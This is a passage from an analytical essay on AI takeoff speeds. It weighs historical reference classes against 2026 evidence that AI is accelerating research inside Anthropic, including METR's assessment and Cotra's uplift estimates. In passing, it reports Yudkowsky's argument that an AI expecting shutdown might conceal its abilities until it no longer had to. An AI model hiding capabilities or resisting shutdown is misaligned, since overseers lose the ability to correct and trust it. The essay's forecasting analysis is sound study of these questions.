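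At the last of these rates, a given trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in any decade. A forecaster could therefore quote 32% for a technology's whole recorded history or 1% for the next decade. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It treats its results as a loose upper bound.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Gradual progress in range therefore produced a sudden jump in crossing speed. AI research could speed up suddenly in a similar way if a model has to be good at every step of a project before it can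 complete one alone.

Believers in a fast takeoff prefer the example of nuclear weapons. Over the thousand or so years before them, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace notes several unusual features of this case, including a newly discovered source of energy, a huge rise in spending, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material.

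Whether a record counts as a jump also depends on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier records. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the data better.

Jumps were rarer in measures of what people wanted from a product. Eleven of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature, such as a ship's size, had a jump of at least a century, counting the less certain ones. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's whole purpose did. The sample is small, but the difference supports the view that progress is smoother where people are trying hard to make it. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that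 transformed image recognition in 2012, did not count as a jump either, although it could be compared with only two years of earlier data.

A self-improvement loop would change the rate of progress, but it would not necessarily cause a sudden jump far ahead of the previous trend. The case studies include several such changes in rate. After a new family of superconductors appeared in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Soon after the invention of printing, the doubling time for book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Changes like these may be a better reference class for takeoff speed than jumps.

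### Technologies that help to make themselves

Weak recursion, in which a technology helps produce more of itself, has been common in history, but it has not led to runaway growth. Iron and railways were limited by shortages of other things they needed. A railway can deliver its own rails, for example, but it still needs land, money and passengers.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared recursive self-improvement to compilers in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). A compiler translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler produces instructions that run faster. Suppose a programmer writes an optimising compiler and translates it with an ordinary one. The result runs slowly but produces fast programs. If it then compiles its own code, it produces a fast version of itself. When that version compiles the same code, it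 produces an exact copy of itself, so the improvement stops until somebody thinks of a better way to optimise.

This is a good argument against a runaway in a system that applies one fixed method to itself. It fits the experiments on purpose-built self-improvers, where gains from rewriting the code around an unchanged model seemed to level off. Chiang's example shows that feeding a program its own code is not enough for a runaway, but it does not tell us much about a program that can invent new optimisations. A compiler cannot do this, whereas AlphaEvolve can, at least in limited settings.

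In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, pointed out that science as a whole already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet he judged that important results arrive at a roughly steady rate, because each field becomes harder as it matures and larger groups of researchers have more trouble coordinating.

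The result of Chollet's argument depends on the scale, as it does for claims about linear progress in chess, and nobody has a natural unit for the importance of a discovery. Science also differs from an AI loop in that it gives scientists better tools but does not produce better brains or let anyone copy a good physicist a million times. His point about coordination may still partly apply to AI researchers, since a million copies would have to divide up the work and share what they found.

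Computer chips are perhaps the closest precedent, because engineers design new chips on computers that contain old ones. According to *From AGI to ASI*, better manufacturing has increased the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. This growth has been steady rather than accelerating. Returns to chip research were high enough for runaway growth, but people did the research, and their number did not double whenever chips improved.

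People did the inventing in every case in this class, so the class shows only what happens when a technology speeds up some of the steps in its own production. It is good evidence about an AI company where people remain the bottleneck, but much weaker evidence about one where they don't.

It is also hard to turn a complete absence of runaways into a number. A common method is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an outcome after it has occurred k times in n cases:

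(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule gives about 17% if there were no runaways among four technologies, and about 1% if there were none among 100. History provides no basis for deciding whether to count iron-making as one case or each new type of furnace separately.

### Shifts in the growth of the world economy

Iron and railways did not run away on their own, but together with many other inventions they were part of the Industrial Revolution, after which the whole economy grew far faster than before. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, takes such shifts as his reference class. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divides human history into periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly constant rate. His figures are approximately as follows:

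| Way of life | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 65 times |

If machine intelligence caused a third shift of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. On this view, the whole economy could change faster than most people imagine in a fast takeoff, even though Hanson is often called a gradualist.

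The estimated size of the next shift comes from only two past shifts, and the early figures are rough guesses based largely on population. Its timing is even less certain. Two shifts in about 10,000 years suggest a chance of roughly 0.2% in any given decade. But if we count in doublings of the economy instead of years, another shift would be due about now, because farming lasted for only about ten doublings and the industrial economy takes 150 years to double ten times. We can't tell from Hanson's figures which unit to use.

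### The evolution of humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Animal brains grew more capable over hundreds of millions of years without any species developing advanced technology. Then one line of apes developed language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase had such large effects on the world.

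The essay also applies this evolutionary timeline to AI. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and complex animals go back about 500 million years. If the history of AI since 1955 followed the same proportions, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. The essay calls this comparison unlikely and forced, which seems right.

The best-known reply comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that chimpanzees were selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology. Some simple changes could therefore have made them much better at technology, but there was little selection for those changes. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such easy gains as soon as they can. Christiano compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department.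 Its sales would shoot up, but few real companies would miss such an obvious gain for so long.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution is still evidence of what is possible. Natural selection got from apes to humans with fairly few genetic changes, and those changes helped with a huge range of tasks that no ancestor had faced. A small change in an AI's design might do the same, whatever its developers were trying to achieve. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also criticizes Christiano's reply, but its criticism led to only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

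I think the precedent is good evidence that a small change in design can have very large effects, but we can infer little from it about how often that happens. It is a single case, and it is subject to a selection effect because only a species that had gone through such a change could be discussing it. Christiano's reply has become stronger because AI companies now train models directly on programming and research tasks.

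### Hanson against Yudkowsky

These classes come from a 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. They agreed that AI could transform the world but disagreed about how widely the transformation would be spread.

Hanson expected a takeoff to involve the whole economy. In his view, intelligence comes from many tools and pieces of knowledge. Different firms would improve different parts, and they would buy, sell and copy one another's improvements. A single project would therefore find it very hard to get far ahead of the rest, just as no single workshop industrialised on its own.

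Yudkowsky expected the decisive improvements to happen inside one system. He thought a small team might find the few key insights that general intelligence requires, and its AI could then improve itself too quickly for the rest of the world to keep up. The process, he thought, might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

He also gave a reason to distrust past trends. Suppose that minds running a million times as fast as ours took over chip design. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between Socrates' birth and Turing's death. It would be odd to expect them to take the usual year and a half to double transistor density, because that figure reflects how fast people work. Manufacturing would still take time, so the chips would not arrive a million times sooner.

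Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the AI industry of 2026 very well. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, but that technology has fallen far behind machine learning. Several companies compete with similar methods, as he would have predicted, and none has yet left the others far behind. But they sell a few very general models, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than a market in thousands of specialised tools.

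### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued for gradual progress in a form that people can check. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history.

He reasoned that a slightly worse but still useful version usually comes before any impressive technology, and that investors would have a strong incentive to build it. If an AI powerful enough to take over the world cost a certain sum, then six months earlier somebody could have spent half as much on a less powerful AI that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

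For AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the test to history. He asked whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000. The records are sparse, so this case is less certain.

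By Christiano's test, the arrival of farming may have been a fast takeoff, while the Industrial Revolution was a slow one. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate, and the older figures may be badly wrong. Still, the result weakens the claim that the world economy has always changed gradually.

Yudkowsky had several objections to using the test for AI. He accepted that new technologies usually have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the ideas has anything like 95% of the effect. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thought that regulation would keep moderately powerful AI from having much effect on output. A self-driving car needs permission to use the road, but a hostile superintelligence would not wait for permission. An AI that expected people to shut it down might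 also conceal its abilities until it no longer had to.

Yudkowsky's most important objection concerns self-improvement. Christiano had argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the design determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. It dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, and explodes if each is 1.001 times the size.

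After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by a similar factor. After 100 generations, each has changed by only about 10%. In a bomb, 100 generations take about a millionth of a second. If a generation of AI takes three months, they take 25 years, so crossing the threshold by a small margin would look gradual. A sudden change would require AI systems to move well past the threshold within a few generations, or generations to become very short. Either might happen, but the existence of a threshold does not by itself make a sudden change likely.

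Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff, and gave it a probability of about a third.

### Continuous is not the same as slow

The debate often conflates continuous progress with slow progress. Progress is continuous if each step is close to the one before, and slow if people have plenty of time to react. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but would kill most people who tried to ski down them. In the model that the essay discusses, progress is continuous, but AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Clearly superhuman AI follows within another year.

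Steady progress in AI can also look sudden in economic statistics, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.1% of the economy and its output grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth would be as follows:

| Year | Growth in AI output | Growth in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 4% |
| 2 | 10 times | 12% |
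| 3 | 10 times | 80% |
| 4 | 10 times | 430% |

AI output grows at a constant rate, but for two years an economist would notice only a moderate boom. The economy's first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, when total output is still less than 20% above where it started, so this would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. If AI output tripled every year instead, the same economy would narrowly count as a slow takeoff.

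The example assumes that AI output simply adds to everything else. If AI needs land, machines or human approval to produce anything of value, these will limit total growth, and the later figures will be much too high. The example still shows that output can be a late indicator, because AI research inside a company could speed up a great deal before the effect appeared in world output.

### How progress since 2022 fits the predictions

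World output has kept growing at its usual few per cent a year, without doubling in four years or in one, so Christiano's test has not produced a result. This growth is consistent with both predictions. Christiano would expect the four-year doubling to come first when AI becomes more powerful, while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary until very near the end.

Progress in AI itself has mostly looked continuous. METR's time horizons have risen along a fairly steady exponential, and each generation of models has been useful enough to sell. *From AGI to ASI* attributes gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This fits the views of Hanson and Christiano better than Yudkowsky's expectation of a decisive insight. AI has also had noticeable effects well before becoming superhuman at everything, so there has been more warning than in the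 most extreme scenarios.

Yet progress has been faster than at least one gradualist expected. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as more than 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI reported gold-level results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's claim that its model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, without tools or internet access. OpenAI also said it had not built the model specially for the contest. A prediction market on the question later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's agreement.

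Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also warned that the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automatic theorem-proving. Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much based on this result alone, and rather less than that if the bet was a poor test of their general views.

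The result was not much of a jump either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* suggests that earlier models already had the ability. Two months before the contest, Google announced that one of its models had solved a "medium-hard" problem from a similar American competition. People who had followed these results closely had less reason to be surprised than those who had last looked in 2022.

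The record so far suggests that AI progress is continuous and fast. This is evidence against the expectation that AI would remain a toy until one sudden discovery, and against the expectation that gradual progress would leave decades for adjustment. But it does not directly test Yudkowsky's main prediction, which is about systems that can do AI research without people, because no system in the record can do that.

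### A class with no cases

Strong recursion has no past cases, so it has no base rate. Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half when there are no cases, but that is only the rule's starting assumption. The rule would give the same probability for any other event that nobody has had a chance to observe.

The absence of past cases is evidence against strong recursion only if there were opportunities for it to happen. Inventors have tried for centuries to build perpetual-motion machines, and their failures are good evidence that nobody will succeed. There have been hardly any attempts at strong recursion, because until recently no machine could do even a small part of the research. This will change as AI companies automate more of their work. If they automate most of it and self-improvement still does not take off, those failures will start to be evidence against strong recursion.

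A forecaster could also combine estimates from several related reference classes, weighting each by how similar it seems to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a rapid loop is 2% if AI resembles earlier technologies that helped to make themselves, 10% if it resembles technologies with sudden jumps, and 80% if it resembles human evolution. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the overall chance is 20%. Human evolution contributes 16 of those 20 percentage points, although it has the smallest weight. Cutting its weight to 10% and giving the difference to the first class lowers the total to about 12%. The forecast therefore depends most on the weight given to human evolution, which is the most doubtful of the three analogies.

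The alternative is to look for particular things that could stop a loop. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report written mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, says that there is no historical precedent to which anyone could fit a forecast of recursive improvement. It lists seven possible frictions instead, each with something that might offset it:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
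|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data run short | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI and more efficient methods |
| Limits of neural networks | The current kind of model cannot go far enough | New designs, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More capable AI researchers |
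| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Learning by interaction, or many systems working together |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability reliably beyond the human level | AI that helps to design and run tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to restrictions | Commercial and international rivalry |

The report does not say which of these will matter most, and treats each as an open research question.

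History helps us judge some of these problems. Research on chips and medicines did get harder, and resources limited how fast railways could spread. But the problems of abstraction and evaluation didn't really arise with iron, railways and chips, because people supplied the new concepts and decided what counted as an improvement. We therefore can't use a base rate from those technologies to predict what happens when a machine has to do both. If AI turns out to be bad at these tasks, the old pattern of weak recursion could continue for a long time, however good the models become at writing code.

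*From AGI to ASI* also suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use the early stages of a loop to predict where it levels off. Ord's warning applies here, since a curve measured over a short range can continue in many different ways. Still, even a few rounds in which AI did most of the research would be more relevant evidence than historical examples such as railways, however many there are. A forecaster who starts with a wide range of probabilities should be ready to revise them substantially in response.

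## What has been observed inside AI companies

No one has yet observed an AI system developing its successor without people. But AI companies record how much their current models help build the next ones, and in 2026 they published some of these figures. METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records. This evidence concerns the training of the most advanced models, so it is more relevant to a self-improvement loop than evidence from railways or chips.

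### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's simplest measure is the share of its new code that Claude writes, which *When AI builds itself* put at more than 80% in May 2026. A high share does not mean that research goes much faster, because writing code is only part of research, and without Claude some of the new code would not have been written at all.

The amount of code per person is a little more informative. According to Anthropic, it was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

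Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, thinks we can still infer a lot from the eightfold increase. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, he finds an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone in every economic model he considers. For illustration, suppose that code has a weight of one third in research output and everything else two thirds. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If the new code is so wordy that the real increase is only fourfold, output rises by about 59%. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and Anthropic's caveat is about his assumption that a line of code has kept its value.

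Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which covers research as a whole rather than just code. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August, but had not reached AL5 in any area. By August, more than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

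The index has several weaknesses. Companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement, so nobody can compare Anthropic with its rivals. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. An AI system can lead a task without choosing it, so even a score of 100% would indicate only weak recursion.

The rise from February to August is striking, but two measurements don't determine the shape of a curve. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027. Zvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the remaining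 tasks are no harder to automate than the first quarter of tasks, and the tests of research judgement suggest they might be harder.

OpenAI's rising success rates on its own research tasks are evidence that agents need less help, but they do not measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also claims "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a measurement.

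### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Recursive self-improvement requires that better models speed up further improvement, not just automate more work. METR therefore tried to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, spent a lot of time helping.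 Anthropic withheld a little information it considered too sensitive. METR accepted no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, though they were important to the result. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place each one on the same timeline as Anthropic's public models by using the date when most employees gained access to it.

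The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR judges that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

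The finding went against what METR would have expected. Research gets harder, and progress relies on growth in compute, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR just found what it expected to find.

### How firm the 1.9 is

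The published interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

This is the same problem of scale that arose with chess ratings. Anyone building an index has to decide how much harder the hardest tasks are than the easy ones, and no natural unit settles this. Recent progress looks faster or slower depending on whether they stretch or compress the top of the scale. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration.

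The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting rate. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the company's normal rate was 13 points, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR lists an unusually low growth rate before late 2025 among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The second explanation casts less doubt on METR's main estimate, but I can't tell from the published evidence which is right.

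Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its technical document for a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes to the newer, unreleased models in METR's data. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos caused a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible.

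About 2 is therefore a fair central estimate, but it rests on a few recent models and a scale that researchers could have built differently. Some acceleration is better supported than a doubling.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

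If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else adds about 0.2 times. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The interviews did not settle how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

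Employees' estimates of their own productivity gains are much higher. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as a company's progress.

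Other surveys give a further reason for caution. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but respondents reported a much smaller gain in the value of their work. On one version of the question, they put this gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. A developer may produce three reports in the time one used to take, but the second and third are often less useful than the first.

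AI still mainly assists people at Anthropic, so the acceleration so far has not required AI that can replace a good researcher. Staff described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, and METR expects that fully autonomous contributions may soon play a larger role.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that shortages of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This matters to the dispute over whether AI labour can make up for a lack of experiments, since Anthropic apparently had not hit a hard limit by October. But METR is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. A company that is still buying chips also might not notice the limit that a fixed supply would impose.

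### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Some of them did.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's assessment harder to check. In a response reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

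This reason is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors may like evidence of fast progress, but it also brings the company closer to its own danger thresholds, so it isn't obvious which way its interests would bias the redactions.

Zvi infers that the benchmark figures are only the part of the argument that METR was allowed to make publicly, and that the full case is stronger. METR's account only partly supports this. METR found the undisclosed evidence more informative, but reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

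McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company stands against its safety policy. The report would be most useful if it included the evidence on what caused the acceleration, because outsiders are least able to assess the cause. His reasons for the redactions suggest that the report may leave this evidence out.

### The August risk report

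On the same day as the assessment, METR published a review of a risk report Anthropic released in August. The two documents show how much the public version of a company's claims can differ from the private one.

The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also said that the company's overall acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's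 conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2, although it has no scientific importance, since the error in the estimate is far larger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

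Those two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests. It found that the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. By November, such a speedup appeared to be happening.

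### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. "Dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
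2. The cause is plausibly the automation of AI R&D, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its filing before its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, believes the company has already crossed it.

Her reading is reasonable but not certain. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times rather than 1.9. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the first condition before the pace has doubled if it expects the acceleration to continue.

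Crossing the threshold would not mean that an intelligence explosion had begun, because a company could meet both conditions with a one-off speed-up that never compounds.

### Cotra's route from doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than twofold.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Cotra measures capability by "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms and compute used to contribute one unit of growth each, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds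 of the growth, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

In the second step, Cotra separates researchers' labour from experiment compute and gives them equal weight (a = 0.5 in the weighted formula). If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, so the uplift would be between 4 and 9.

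The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Suppose research labour used to double every year, and the faster pace requires it to double every six months. After a year, labour must have quadrupled rather than doubled, and AI has to supply the difference because the company cannot hire people that quickly. Cotra therefore puts the uplift needed after several months of accelerated progress at perhaps 10, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

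Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people who have to coordinate get less done than one person with ten times as long.

The result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. I would give it little weight. The polls are very weak evidence, and the calculation is sensitive enough to match a wide range of answers. The table applies the first two steps to different estimates of the overall speed-up, with equal contributions from algorithms and compute:

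| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

METR would not be surprised by either 1.3 or 3, and that range alone means the uplift could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 25. The estimate also depends on the weight given to labour. Tripling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about 5.2 if that weight were two thirds instead of half, and 27 if it were one third.

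The calculation still shows which beliefs are consistent with each other. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had as much effect as every employee working four hours for each actual hour. Someone who agrees, and who thinks the newer models are not much better, should either doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress or reject one of Cotra's assumptions. In their September estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assumed an uplift of 4 and found the feedback loops too weak to sustain an acceleration. If Cotra is right about today's models, the uplift they assumed is now out of date.

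### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, because better models would speed up researchers more, and those researchers would produce better models sooner. Her naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation gives full recursive self-improvement in less than a year.

Anthropic has just made about two years' worth of progress in one year. If each further two years' worth doubled the pace again, the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three months, and so on. All the later rounds together would fit into 12 months, which is Chalmers's speed explosion.

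A slightly different assumption gives a much less dramatic result. Suppose that each two years' worth of progress raises the pace by the same amount, from 2 to 3 to 4 times the old rate. Anthropic would then make about 3.3 years' worth of progress in the next 12 months. If the pace stayed at 2 times the old rate, it would make two years' worth.

METR's main measurement cannot distinguish between these cases. It compares the growth rate before October 2025 with the rate after it, so it is evidence that the pace rose, but not that it keeps rising. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and it sees a "significant risk" of faster acceleration because it found no strong diminishing returns. But for acceleration to continue, returns would have to stay high for several more rounds. Ord's point about measurements over a short range applies especially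 to one year of data from one company.

I therefore take Cotra's extrapolation seriously as a possibility, but I wouldn't treat it as the most likely outcome. It holds only if the doubling is real, AI is the main cause, and each round raises the pace by a constant percentage. The published evidence supports the first two conditions reasonably well, but there is very little support for the third.

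### Reasons to doubt that a loop has taken hold

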